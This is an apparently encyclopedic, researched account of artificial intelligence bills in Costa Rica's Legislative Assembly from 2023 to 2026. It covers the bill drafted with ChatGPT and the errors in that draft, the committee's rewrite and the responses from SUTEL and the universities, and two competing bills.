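# Artificial intelligence bills in Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly, 2023 to 2026

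## The bill written with ChatGPT, May 2023

Costa Rica has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2023, five deputies in its Legislative Assembly filed a bill that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written for them. Deputies have since filed two more general bills, along with narrower ones on online manipulation, personal data and deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show a real person or event). As of December 2026, none of these bills appears to have become law.

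The first bill is number 23.771. Costa Ricans refer to a bill by the number of its *expediente*, the file under which the Assembly processes it, and that number stays the same even if a committee rewrites every article.

### From filing to law

The Legislative Assembly has a single chamber. Under the *Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica* (1949), published with its later reforms by the electoral court, the Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones, voters elect 57 deputies by province for four years, and no deputy may serve two terms in a row. Any deputy may file a bill. The Assembly numbers it, publishes it in the official gazette and assigns it to a committee, which can consult experts and public bodies, amend the text and recommend for or against it in a report. The full Assembly, or plenary, must then approve the bill in two debates on non-consecutive days. An ordinary bill needs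 a majority of the deputies present, which can be as few as 20 votes because the quorum is 38. The executive then signs the bill or vetoes it within ten working days, and 38 deputies can override a veto.

The Assembly controls its own agenda for only half the year, from August to October and from February to April. In the other months the executive decides which bills the deputies may take up. A bill that deputies file in May therefore waits until August before a committee can work on it, unless the executive calls it up sooner.

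The time limits come from the Assembly's rules of procedure, which it overhauled in 2019. Under the wording unanimously recommended by a special committee of the Asamblea Legislativa (2019), a standing committee has 60 working days to report on a bill once the bill enters its agenda. It can extend that period once, by another 60, and then it must vote. Under article 119 of the rules, the Assembly archives a bill four calendar years after its start and treats it as never filed. Deputies can grant more time only by a vote of two thirds of all members, held before the four years run out. The Asamblea Legislativa's adopted reform, Acuerdo 6745-18-19, amended article 119, among others. Committees still track the deadline, and the Asamblea Legislativa's *Dictamen Negativo Minoria* (2026), a minority report on a bill from October 2022, has an entry for it.

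Bill 23.771 reaches its four-year limit on 30 May 2027. Extending that limit would take 38 votes, nearly twice the minimum needed to pass the bill. The five sponsors will not be in the Assembly to seek those votes, because their terms ended in April 2026 and the Constitution barred them from running for consecutive terms.

### The filing

Vanessa Castro, a deputy of the centre-right Partido Unidad Social Cristiana (PUSC), filed the bill on Tuesday 30 May 2023. According to the Spanish news agency EFE, her four co-sponsors came from different parties. Rocío Alfaro sat for the left-wing Frente Amplio and Olga Morera for the conservative Nueva República. José Joaquín Hernández belonged to the Partido Liberación Nacional, the country's traditional social democratic party, and Manuel Morales to the Partido Progreso Social Democrático, on whose ticket Rodrigo Chaves had won the presidency a year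 earlier. The same five names appear in the *Dictamen Afirmativo de Mayoría*, the later report in which the science committee (Comisión Permanente Especial de Ciencia, Tecnología y Educación) recommended that the plenary pass the bill.

In an earlier draft of the Asamblea Legislativa's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica*, the fifth name typed under the text is Johana Obando instead of Alfaro, who appears in the filed version. Obando later became the bill's best-known critic. Her name is typed, not signed, so the draft does not establish that she ever agreed to sponsor the bill.

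The filed version of the *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica) begins with the prompt the deputies gave ChatGPT-4. They told it to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser, use technical vocabulary, generate a bill regulating AI with the Constitution of 1949 in mind, and ask about anything it was unsure of. They called the prompt "sequential", which suggests a longer exchange, but printed only one message. The bill doesn't include any questions ChatGPT may have asked, or any answers.

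The sponsors then explained that they wanted to open a discussion and find out whether Costa Rica should regulate AI and, if so, how to do it with people at the centre. They had left ChatGPT's output unaltered, knowing that a committee could bring in experts and improve the text. They also wrote that a small country should not feel unable to be disruptive.

An explanatory statement by ChatGPT follows this preface. It fits poorly with the preface, in which the deputies were asking whether the country needed a law, because it contains a request that "the Congress of the Republic" pass this one promptly. Costa Rica's legislature has been called the Legislative Assembly since 1949; "Congress of the Republic" is the name used in Peru and Guatemala.

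The draft was filed almost unaltered. The Assembly's Parliamentary Services department reviewed the text for form before it went onto the legislative information system on 31 May. The filed version has better grammar and punctuation in places, but it keeps the draft's errors of substance.

### What the articles would require

The bill has nineteen articles, and its main instrument is a register. Under article 5, developers would have to register their AI systems with "the competent authority" and describe each system's purpose, functions, algorithms and security measures. The bill sets no threshold for registration. Article 2 defines AI as technologies and algorithms that let computers perform tasks and make decisions autonomously, in imitation of human perception, learning, reasoning and decision-making. This definition arguably covers both the face recognition that unlocks a phone and a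 system that decides who gets a loan.

Article 7 comes closer to a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do, as in the European Union's AI Act. It would require a prior impact assessment for systems that pose a high risk to fundamental rights, fairness or safety, covering possible bias, discrimination, transparency and explainability. But the bill does not define high risk, and article 16 removes the distinction. It would require every developer and user of an AI system, which read literally includes anyone using ChatGPT, to assess the system's effects on human rights before putting it to use.

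A new regulator, the Autoridad Reguladora de Inteligencia Artificial, or ARIA, would enforce the law. Article 12 would give it technical and operational autonomy, State funding and any other income the law allows. The article has no provision on who would run ARIA, who would appoint them or where in the State it would sit. It also overlaps with article 6, which would set up a competent authority to audit registered systems, investigate complaints and impose penalties, and with article 15, which would encourage "independent entities" with powers to investigate and punish human rights violations. The bill leaves unclear whether a company would have one supervisor or several.

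Article 13 of the bill provides for "proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions, including fines and temporary or permanent bans, which would depend on the gravity of the breach, the intent behind it and the damage. It sets no amounts or ranges for the fines and does not match particular breaches to particular penalties. Article 39 of the Constitution allows punishment only for offences that an earlier law sanctions, so ARIA might have had trouble enforcing any fine if courts held it to that standard.

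Article 15 would have given citizens the right to ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision that affected them, challenge it and obtain a review. It would also have banned the use of AI for discriminatory decisions and promised retraining, relocation and fair compensation to workers facing automation. However, the bill does not specify who would pay the compensation or how long a review could take.

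Much of the rest of the bill leaves rules to be written later. Under article 11, unnamed authorities would at some point draw up guidelines or standards for health, finance, transport, education, justice and public administration. Article 18 provides for a gradual introduction with deadlines for different sectors but does not set them, while the closing line would bring the whole law into force on publication. The text is inconsistent on personal data, since article 10 would call for informed consent "whenever possible" but article 15 would require explicit consent. Neither article mentions Law 8968 of 2011, Costa Rica's existing data protection law, or PRODHAB, the agency that enforces it.

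### Article 4 and the Constitution

The prompt had asked above all for a bill that took account of the Constitution. Article 4 is ChatGPT's attempt to do this. It introduces "some relevant aspects of the Constitution that could complement the proposed legislation", which reads like a chatbot's reply to a follow-up question, and probably was. It then lists a series of rights and cites a constitutional article by number for five of them. The table compares those five citations with the Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones edition of the Constitution.

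| Right in article 4 of the bill | Constitutional article ChatGPT cited | Content of that article | Where the Constitution protects the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity as the supreme value | 1 | Costa Rica is a democratic, free, independent, multiethnic and pluricultural republic | 33, which forbids discrimination contrary to human dignity |
| An effective remedy before the courts | 9 | The form of government, the three branches of the State and the electoral court | 41 (redress for injuries, prompt justice) and 48 (habeas corpus and *amparo*) |
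| Freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and spread information | 28 | Nobody may suffer harassment or persecution for expressing opinions | 28, together with 29 on publishing without prior censorship |
| Equality before the law | 33 | Equality before the law | 33 |
| Privacy | 24 | Privacy and the secrecy of communications | 24 |

Two of the five citations are plainly wrong. Article 1 is a single sentence about what kind of republic Costa Rica is, and it does not mention dignity. An outdated copy cannot explain the errors, since article 1 was last reformed in 2015 and article 9 in 2003. Germany's Basic Law opens with human dignity, and a model trained on many constitutions may have blended them, but this is a guess.

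The mistake about article 9 matters more in practice, because a person contesting an algorithm's decision could not rely on that article. They could rely on article 41, under which everyone must find redress in the laws for harm to their person, property or moral interests, and on article 48, which creates the *amparo*, a direct appeal to the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court for the protection of fundamental rights. Article 9 does prohibit branches of government from delegating their own functions. That rule bears only loosely on the deputies' decision to have a chatbot write the bill, since drafting a text is far from enacting it.

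The citation for free expression is partly correct. Article 28 of the Constitution protects people from persecution for their opinions, but ChatGPT also attributed to it the freedom to seek, receive and spread information. That wording comes from the American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty to which Costa Rica is a party.

The wrong article numbers make article 4 less useful, because its only function was to connect the new rules to the constitutional provisions behind them. The rights it lists do exist in the Constitution under other numbers, and an assistant with a copy could have corrected the list in a few minutes. Passing the bill would not have changed the Constitution, because an ordinary law cannot do that.

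### Numbers without sources and other slips

The explanatory statement ChatGPT wrote for the bill uses two statistics to argue for a law. According to "recent reports", 60% of organisations worldwide regard the lack of clear rules as one of the main obstacles to using AI ethically and safely. The statement also estimates that 85% of AI projects run into trouble because of biased algorithms and a lack of explainability. It does not name the reports, the organisations or a year, so readers cannot check either figure. A few paragraphs later, it cites "alarming statistics" as one reason the Assembly should act.

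The bill is also out of date on the foreign law it presents as a model. It cites the European Union's data protection regulation and AI ethics guidelines but not the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years before the bill was filed.

The definitions contain a more serious problem. Article 2 defines "algorithmic responsibility" as the attribution of responsibility to AI agents for the results of their decisions, and it defines an AI agent as a computer system that performs specific tasks. Together, the two definitions make the software responsible, although a program has no money to pay a fine and no legal personality that would let a court summon it. Article 3 instead places responsibility on the people and companies that develop and use AI. The bill never uses the phrase "algorithmic responsibility" again, so the definition might have had no effect, but a developer's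 lawyer might also have used it to argue that the developer was not liable.

Article 14 is even odder. In four paragraphs, it lists what the General Telecommunications Law "could" contain: provisions on radio spectrum for AI-based networks, users' privacy, network security and technical standards. The article amends nothing and imposes no duties. The telecommunications law had existed since 2008, so anyone could have checked what it contained. Here too, ChatGPT seems to have been answering a question about how the two laws might interact, and its answer went into the bill as an article.

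### Reactions in 2023

Early coverage focused mostly on the bill's novelty. Castro told EFE that AI had written the whole bill. She argued that nobody could hold back a technology with so many users, so the country should use it for people's development. Her party announced it as the country's first bill made with AI. The Tico Times' *Harnessing AI*, published on 2 June, praised the initiative as groundbreaking and noted Castro's wish to hear from experts in different fields. It also said the bill set limits on the capabilities of AI systems, but none of the bill's nineteen articles would do so.

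*ChatGPT drafts law as Latin America seeks to regulate AI*, a mid-2023 article from Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, reported Obando's criticism. She supported regulating AI but opposed this bill because, she said, ChatGPT had made up statistics and articles of the Constitution. The constitutional articles exist, but ChatGPT invented the content of two of them, so she was right in substance. The bill gives no source for the statistics, but that alone doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them up.

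Her main objection was that the bill was a "list of good wishes". She asked which fundamental rights and international conventions it was based on, saying it mentioned none. She was right about the conventions, since the bill refers to treaties throughout but never names one. She was too harsh about the rights, given the lists in articles 4 and 15. But her general criticism fits the bill's penalties, which had no amounts, and its sector rules, which were left to be written later, and correcting the constitutional citations would not have answered it.

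It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the vagueness. Context counted Costa Rica as the eighth Latin American country to discuss or approve an AI law within a year, and found the same complaint across the region. A Mexican bill from March 2023 would have encouraged an ethical framework for AI without describing one. In Brazil, Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic bias and a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said that a framework the lower house approved in 2021 consisted mostly of principles and lacked means of enforcement. A chatbot trained on such texts could be expected to produce a similarly vague bill.

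Silva and the other outside expert in the article, Francisco Garijo, president of the Ibero-American Society of Artificial Intelligence, raised concerns that are relevant to the Costa Rican bill, though neither was commenting on it. Garijo described the region as colonised by the products of a few American multinationals and wanted local products that could compete. The Costa Rican deputies had used one of those American products, ChatGPT, to write their bill. Silva worried about who takes part in making the rules. Brazil's Senate had set up a commission of 18 jurists and 80 experts, which produced a 900-page report in favour of risk-based rules, and he objected that none of the jurists or experts came from the country's racial minorities. By comparison, very few people had been involved in drafting bill 23.771, though its sponsors intended to consult others afterwards.

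Castro told Context that many reactions had been positive and that many other people had thought the exercise very risky. She concluded that AI is "just another legislative tool that still needs the human hand", and did not claim that the text was finished. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since the sponsors had announced from the start that a committee would have to improve the bill. But it does not explain why they left the constitutional citations unchecked. They could have kept ChatGPT's wording intact, as they wished, and attached a page of corrections.

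Technical Services, the Assembly's non-partisan legal department, records in its *Informe Tecnico* (2025) on a later AI bill that bill 23.771 entered the science committee's agenda on 7 September 2023, about five weeks after the ordinary sessions opened. The committee rewrote the bill in 2024, after public forums had been held. In May 2026, the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies still described the ChatGPT version, with ARIA and the register of systems, in its entry *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica* (2026).

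## Committee review and rewriting of the first bill, 2023 to 2026

On 30 April 2024, almost eight months after bill 23.771 entered its agenda, the science committee sent public bodies a substitute text, a full rewrite under the same number. It had 16 articles instead of 19. It dropped ARIA, the new regulator that ChatGPT had proposed, and made the Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) the lead body for AI. The consultation letters gave the law's title as "Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica Chapter I: General Provisions", apparently because someone had included the first chapter heading by mistake.

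### The replies

In its report of 12 September 2024, the Comisión Permanente Especial de Ciencia, Tecnología y Educación listed 24 bodies or groups of bodies it had consulted, including UNESCO, the public universities, the ombudsman, the bar association and the chambers of industry and technology. The list includes the justice ministry but not PRODHAB, the data protection agency within that ministry.

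The committee summarised eight replies. MICITT called its new role a considerable advance and liked the link between the law and the national AI strategy, but it asked the deputies to state where the money would come from, which they never did. ChatGPT's draft had provided for State funding of ARIA, whereas the final text would have MICITT register, supervise and audit AI systems with no funding clause.

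The economy ministry found "a level of generality and imprecision" in the text. Deputy Johana Obando had made a similar criticism of the ChatGPT version a year earlier. The innovation agency, Promotora Costarricense de Innovación e Investigación, wanted a law that was clear, precise and self-explanatory. It warned against empty wording and articles that make sense only when read with another law.

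The other replies were less useful to the committee. The rural development institute and the Universidad Técnica Nacional supported regulation in general terms, and the Banco Nacional had no comments. The Costa Rican Association of International Law declined to give an official view but quoted Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, on the "enormous benefits" AI could bring humanity. The committee used his phrase in its own conclusions.

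The longest reply, at 28 pages, came from SUTEL, the regulator and competition authority for telecommunications. The committee's summary reduced it to one sentence, a recommendation that any AI law be consistent with existing laws in sectors such as telecommunications. This understates SUTEL's influence, because the deputies copied whole passages of its letter into the bill.

### SUTEL's three opinions

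The first opinion, SUTEL's *Informe de opinión desde la perspectiva de la competencia* (2024), is an internal document dated 15 May. In it, the competition directorate applied a guide SUTEL adopted in 2022 for testing whether a proposed rule harms competition. The guide's 19 questions cover barriers to entering a market, limits on how companies compete, companies' incentives to compete and consumers' choices.

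The economists answered no to 18 of the questions and yes to one, whether the bill would create regulatory uncertainty. Article 6 of the April text required an impact assessment before anyone used a high-risk AI system, but it did not specify how to tell whether a risk was high, how to carry out the assessment or how often to repeat it. The directorate argued that companies might put off investing if they could not predict what the law would require, and that telecommunications would suffer.

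The next step in the guide is to test whether a restriction is justified. Article 6 passed three of the six tests because the directorate considered it necessary, proportionate and indispensable, but not effective, transparent or predictable. The directorate did not find a less restrictive way to reach the same goal, so it advised keeping the assessment and writing the missing rules.

Some of the directorate's answers are open to question. It found the assessment proportionate because the cost would be lower than that of the harm it might prevent, but gave no figures for either. It also concluded that the bill would not make it more expensive to enter a market. That question concerned telecommunications companies, but they also develop and use AI, and article 12 required every developer and user of AI to assess the effects on human rights first.

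SUTEL wanted the law itself to set out risk categories, the duties attached to each, the banned practices and the penalties. It also wanted chatbots to identify themselves to users, and asked for legal authority to create sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can test new products under relaxed rules. Yet it advised the deputies to regulate no more than necessary, citing the internet, which it said had flourished because governments left it alone. Its requests conflict somewhat with this advice, but less than they might seem to, because a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than a vague one.

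Thirteen days later, the directorate withdrew this opinion and issued another under the same title, following recommendations from an adviser to SUTEL's governing council. SUTEL's second *Informe de opinión desde la perspectiva de la competencia* (2024) repeats most of the analysis in a milder tone. Where the first version said Article 6 had "fallen short", the second said it "could be reinforced". The directorate also added a request that the deputies clarify whether MICITT would be the regulator of AI as well as the lead body. Costa Rica separates these roles in telecommunications, where the ministry sets policy and SUTEL regulates.

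The deputies did not receive this version. SUTEL's formal opinion to the Assembly, *Criterio sobre el texto sustitutivo del proyecto de ley expediente N° 23771* (2024), is dated 10 July but reproduces the withdrawn opinion of 15 May. The Assembly therefore received the harsher wording without the question about MICITT's double role. The letter does not explain why, but the most likely reason is a clerical mistake.

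Two other SUTEL directorates contributed to the July letter. The markets directorate thought registering and supervising every AI system would be very complex, and suggested defining which systems the duty covered. It asked who would carry out the impact assessments, and why users as well as developers had to assess effects on human rights. It also proposed an ethical principle on environmental impact.

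The quality directorate went further and redrafted the articles. Its version would require MICITT to obtain SUTEL's technical opinion on matters within SUTEL's remit, and to justify any departure from that opinion on grounds of public order or national interest. The directorate based this on an existing radio spectrum rule, which requires the executive to give such reasons when it rejects SUTEL's advice on a concession.

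The committee adopted this redraft almost word for word in five articles and a definition. It did not accept the other half of the proposal, which was to shift MICITT's role towards coordination and guidance. SUTEL's version of the article dropped the ministry's title of lead body. The September text restored the title and gave the ministry the added power to issue public policy on AI.

Article 18 provides for periodic review of the law and for changes after consultation. SUTEL's sentence, copied into this article, requires MICITT to justify any departure from SUTEL's opinion on those changes. This wrongly implies that the ministry can amend the law, which only the Assembly can do.

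### The text of September 2024

Seven deputies signed the affirmative majority report on the bill. They included Vanessa Castro and Rocío Alfaro, who had sponsored the original, and Obando, who had opposed it. The report does not include Obando's reasons for signing, but the text had changed since she criticised it. The other signatories were José Pablo Sibaja, Andrea Álvarez, Pilar Cisneros and Kattia Rivera.

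Committee members acknowledged in the report that Technical Services had not yet delivered its legal study of the bill when they voted. They also wrote that the consultation had exposed significant legal gaps and that the new text was drafted to close them.

The table compares the bill that the Asamblea Legislativa published in 2023 with the 18 articles the committee approved.

| Matter | Bill as filed, May 2023 | Committee text, September 2024 |
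|---|---|---|
| Supervision | ARIA, a new regulator with State funding | MICITT, with technical opinions from SUTEL and no funding clause |
| Register of AI systems | Developers must register their systems | MICITT is in charge of registration, but no article obliges anyone to register |
| Risk | Prior assessment for high-risk systems, with no definition of high risk | Four tiers of risk, alongside the prior assessment |
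| Penalties | Fines and bans, with no amounts | A reference to existing law |
| Automated decisions | Rights to an explanation, a challenge and a review | A right to know how a system decides and by what criteria |
| Workers facing automation | Retraining, relocation and compensation | Training and retraining, which MICITT would promote |
| Data protection law | Not mentioned | Systems must comply with Law 8968 |

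The biggest addition is article 13, which sorts AI into four tiers along the lines of the European Union's AI Act:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the article bans systems that manipulate people's behaviour or exploit their vulnerabilities, and some biometric systems, such as emotion recognition at work.
- **High risk:** critical infrastructure, medical devices and other systems must meet strict requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity.
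- **Limited risk:** providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and systems that create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.
- **Minimal risk:** spam filters and video games face no specific restrictions, though companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

This covers much of what SUTEL had asked for. But the article reads like a summary of a law. It gives examples of high-risk systems "among others" but no method for classifying the rest, so a bank could not tell whether its credit-scoring software was high risk. Article 3 defines high risk as grave and irreversible consequences "in critical areas of artificial intelligence", which would seem to exclude a wrongly refused loan, since a bank can reverse its decision. But Article 7 requires an assessment wherever there is a high risk to fundamental rights, fairness or safety, which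 could well include the loan.

Article 14 undermines the tiers by applying the same requirement to every system. It keeps the rule, written by ChatGPT and questioned by the markets directorate, that every developer and user must assess a system's effects on human rights before putting it to use. It also adopts SUTEL's proposal that the results go to both MICITT and SUTEL. A company installing a spam filter would face no specific restrictions under article 13 but would have to file a human rights report with both bodies under article 14.

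Article 3 also implies a permit system. It describes "impact analysis" as a prior study used to decide whether to approve or reject an AI system's implementation, but no later article provides for such approval or names who would grant it. If a court applied this definition, companies might need permission to use any AI system.

### Bans without penalties

In the explanatory part of its report, the committee argued that Costa Rica needed provisions to punish malicious uses of AI, especially the manipulation of public opinion during elections. The bill it approved contains no such provisions. Article 12, headed "Sanctions", is a single sentence requiring any harm to people or companies to be assessed under existing law.

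An employer that used emotion recognition on its staff would therefore breach article 13 but face no penalty for the breach itself. Workers who could prove harm might win damages, but they could have sued without the new law. The rewrite is weaker on this point than the original ChatGPT draft, which provided for fines, though vaguely.

Technical Services would probably have objected. Two weeks after the committee's vote, Technical Services adviser Sancho Rivera (2024) criticised the rival bill 24.484 in *Informe jurídico* because the bill's prohibitions carried no penalty and so gave nobody a reason to obey them.

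### What survived from the ChatGPT draft

The committee removed all but one of the constitutional citations that ChatGPT had put in article 4. Article 4 of the September text still wrongly attributes the principle of human dignity to article 1 of the Constitution. By then the bill had been before the committee for a year, and none of the eight replies pointed out the error, according to the committee's summaries.

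The rewritten bill also kept the definition of "algorithmic responsibility" unchanged. That definition places responsibility on the software, but article 5 now makes developers, implementers and operators responsible for the consequences of automated decisions.

Article 17 of the rewritten bill, on research and training, has three paragraphs of rules and then ends with a remark about the draft: "This approach adds key areas of research and an explicit mention" of the most relevant AI techniques. The sentence imposes no duty. It looks like an editor's note or the explanation a chatbot gives after revising a paragraph, but its origin is not documented. If the plenary passed the bill as it stands, the remark would become part of Costa Rican law.

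### The universities' objection

The Constitution gives Costa Rica's public universities independence in how they operate and govern themselves. Article 88 requires the Assembly to hear them before it passes a bill that directly concerns them. The committee consulted them on the April text and again on 8 October 2024, almost four weeks after recommending the bill to the plenary.

The legal office of the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, a public university, has three working days under university procedure to review a bill, but it delivered its opinion on this one in July 2025, nine months after receiving it. In May 2025 the university's governing council had decided not to comment on the April version, because the lawyers had advised that the bill's legislative status made an opinion unnecessary.

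The lawyers now recommended opposing the bill. Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025) records their concern that MICITT, as lead body, could interfere in universities' training programmes, knowledge transfer and research.

The council reached a milder conclusion on 13 August 2025. It noted that the lawyers had identified no article that directly intruded on the universities' autonomy, only a possible intrusion that depended on how the government regulated and applied the law. The council considered naming a ministry to lead AI policy a normal use of State power, but it saw a risk in the combination of MICITT's functions. The ministry would coordinate with education authorities, promote specialised training, write the national AI strategy, and have powers of supervision and audit. Nothing in the text made its coordination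 voluntary for universities. The council therefore asked for a clause stating that MICITT's powers could not be interpreted or applied so as to subordinate the universities or limit their autonomy in teaching, research and community outreach.

The council's argument was stronger, since "promote" and "coordinate" are weak verbs and one added sentence would rule out the worst readings of them. But neither the council nor the lawyers based their case on article 14, which seems to intrude more directly on university autonomy. It would require a university laboratory that developed an AI system to send MICITT a human rights assessment before using the system. A general clause on autonomy would leave room for dispute about whether that duty still applied.

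Another public university, the distance-learning UNED, had a legal opinion on the bill awaiting discussion in 2025, according to UNED's *Agenda CPL 023 2025* (2025).

### On the plenary agenda

The bill has been on the plenary's agenda since 23 October 2024. In July 2025 the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's lawyers noted that the Technical Services report was still missing. There is no sign that the department has delivered one since, or that the deputies have amended the bill or voted on it.

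People outside the Assembly have also begun proposing laws. Murillo (2026), in *Presentan proyecto de ley para gobernanza de IA y robótica*, reported in August that the Assembly's office for citizens' initiatives had received a proposal on AI and robotics that aimed, among other things, to reduce existential risk. A month later, a technology chamber proposed a framework law on AI, blockchain and digital assets, which Murillo (2026), in *Cámara tecnológica propone ley para regular IA y criptoactivos en Costa Rica*, described as an attempt to provide clear rules. Both proposals suggest that the question of how to regulate AI was still unsettled in late 2026, though they prove nothing about bill 23.771 itself.

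As of December 2026, the bill appears to be still waiting for a first debate. All seven deputies who signed the report left the Assembly when their terms ended in April 2026. The bill will lapse on 30 May 2027 unless their successors vote to extend the deadline. Before then, the successors will control the agenda for one more period, from February to April.

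## Two competing general bills, 2023 to 2026

Two other bills, 23.919 and 24.484, compete with Bill 23.771. Bill 23.919 would mainly create a programme to promote AI, run by a new commission. Bill 24.484 is shorter and would mainly require State permission for the riskiest systems. Like the rewritten 23.771, both would make MICITT the lead body for AI.

### The promotion bill

Deputy Óscar Izquierdo Sandí proposed bill 23.919, the Law for the Responsible Promotion of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica, according to the Universidad de Costa Rica's *La Gaceta Universitaria* (2026). The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Legislative trends in the regulation of artificial intelligence in Central America* (2025), produced with the digital rights organisation IPANDETEC, gives 6 September 2023 as the filing date. The OECD's *Law for the Responsible Promotion of Artificial Intelligence in Costa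 Rica (23919)* (2026) gives October. September is more likely, because a copy of the bill seems to have been online that month.

The original text had 44 articles, and the substitute text of March 2025 has 48. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.919* (2025) includes most of the 48. Many of them list things the State would encourage. Article 17, for example, would have the agriculture ministry offer incentives for digital farming to fight pests, soil erosion and red tide, and would let banks give farmers and fishers special credit for AI.

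Article 7 would create an inter-agency commission, the Comisión Interinstitucional para el Desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial (CIDIA), chaired by MICITT's minister. The other eight seats would go to four ministries (foreign trade, education, environment and health), the council of public university rectors, the scientific community, the data protection agency PRODHAB and CAMTIC, the chamber of technology companies. The commission would hold one ordinary meeting a month. Article 8 gives it 29 functions, which include carrying out the national AI strategy, training public employees and writing a code of ethics. It would also approve certificates for high-risk projects, suspend systems whose harm cannot be mitigated and designate regulators for particular sectors.

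The commission would therefore both promote and police AI, and its members would include an industry representative. Under article 47, it would also receive the money from fines to spend on AI research and development.

An ethical, technical and scientific committee would advise the commission. Its members would be academics, AI specialists and representatives of government and business, but the bill leaves their number and selection to later regulations. Article 10 makes the committee's opinion a "fundamental condition" for any project that is high risk or has been declared of public interest. The commission would then approve or reject the project. The article does not settle whether the commission could approve a project against the committee's advice.

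The rules on the high-risk certificate are inconsistent. Under article 8, the certificate is for projects declared of public interest. Under article 47, anyone who develops or uses AI without a certificate would face a fine of five to 20 base salaries, a unit that Costa Rican law uses to set fines. If only declared projects need the certificate, a bank could avoid it by never seeking a declaration. But read literally, article 47 would require a certificate even of a shopkeeper who used a chatbot.

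The timetable adds to the problem. The executive would have 12 months to write the regulations, and existing users of AI would have 12 months to comply with the law, so a company might not learn what the certificate required until it became liable for not having one.

The emergency clause, in article 39 on cybersecurity, would let MICITT declare a national emergency in a security crisis that endangered the public interest, "in accordance with specialised legislation". The clause may add little if that legislation already provides for such emergencies. Article 21 could have more effect, because it would let the State suspend AI activities of public interest in a national emergency or a high-risk situation, if the executive gave written reasons.

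The text also looks unfinished. Article 46, on complaints, has the bracketed note "complete citation" after its reference to the law on administrative courts.

### Objections to the promotion bill

IPANDETEC's February 2025 criticism was of the original version. The Forum on Information and Democracy noted that the bill regulated risk assessment without defining "risk" or "high risk", and that it did not define "security crisis" or "national emergency". The March 2025 text added a definition of high-risk systems in article 4, but the emergency clause still lacks definitions.

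The analysis also argued that Central American countries should base their AI laws on human rights instead of risk. The missing definitions do not support this conclusion, since deputies could add them. The two approaches are also compatible, because a law can grant everyone the same rights and still require more safeguards for AI in a hospital than for AI in a video game.

On 10 February 2026, the University of Costa Rica's council advised the Assembly not to pass the March 2025 text until deputies had considered its comments. It had given the same advice about the original in April 2024 and found that most of its earlier comments still applied. The council raised the issue of university autonomy and described the text as more declaratory than operational. It wanted a better definition of AI and explicit bans on emotion recognition, predictive surveillance and social scoring. It also noted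 that the bill did not explain how a project would obtain a declaration of public interest, or from whom. This gap is serious because the register and much of the certificate system depend on the declaration.

Some of the council's requests are in tension with its own warnings. It warned that certification could make developing AI too expensive for small companies, and that the bill already placed a heavy burden on MICITT. Yet it proposed compulsory liability insurance for high-risk systems, which MICITT would administer, and a new ombudsman for "algorithmic rights". The council also called for joint liability, overlooking article 40, which would already make those who develop or implement AI jointly liable, without proof of fault, for harm to others.

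The university's legal office gave the most useful advice, recommending that the Assembly combine its AI bills to avoid passing disconnected rules.

### The authorisation bill

Bill 24.484, the Law for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, entered the Assembly on 6 August 2024 with 18 articles. Under Article 6, developing, deploying or offering an AI system in listed areas would require evaluation and authorisation by the State. These areas included public and private health services, medical research and public education, according to the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre los proyectos de ley* (2025). MICITT would run the procedure under regulations it had yet to write.

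The bill would also have prohibited many uses of AI, including exploiting vulnerable groups, manipulating people subliminally and rating individuals. It would have barred judges from using AI to write judgments, the executive from using it to write decrees, and the legislature from using it to write bills, as five deputies had done the year before with bill 23.771.

In the Technical Services report of 26 September 2024, Sancho Rivera praised the bill's intention and found fault with most of its substance:

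- **Reach abroad:** article 1 applied the law to people and companies in other countries, where Costa Rica has no power to enforce it. The practical effect would be "little short of nil".
- **Principles:** articles 2 and 3 contained 19 considerations and 17 principles but no means of applying them.
- **Authorisation:** article 6 did not identify the authority that would grant it, and the drafters seemed to have ignored the State's limited technical capacity.
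- **Biometrics:** article 7 allowed biometric identification only with a court order in investigations of serious crimes, which the bill did not define. Taken to the extreme, this would ban unlocking a phone with a fingerprint.
- **Prohibitions:** besides the lack of penalties, nobody had the job of enforcing them.
- **Money:** the bill came with no estimate of what the new duties would cost.
- **Institutions:** PRODHAB had no role. The MICITT directorate that would run the system did not exist, because the drafters had merged two separate ones.

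Sancho Rivera's one mistake was thinking that article 6 omitted health services. His overall verdict, that the bill was mostly "soft law" with little practical effect, also understates the effect of the authorisation requirement. A hospital would have had to wait for MICITT's permission before using a diagnostic system.

### How far the rewrite fixed the faults

The science committee adopted a substitute text on 23 October 2025. The Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la Implementación de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2025) has 16 articles and addresses some of the criticisms better than others.

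The rule on reach abroad is much better. The law would apply to foreign companies that offer AI systems in Costa Rica or whose activities have significant effects there, and courts would have to interpret this reach narrowly. Article 16 would let MICITT ask foreign authorities for help under existing treaties. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the country would still be hard, but article 15 would also let MICITT temporarily ban the company's system from operating in Costa Rica.

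The principles changed less. There are now 12, and people who develop or use AI still only have to "take them into account". Article 4 grants rights to an explanation, to challenge an automated decision and, depending on the risk, to have a human decide. No article specifies who would hear a challenge or how quickly.

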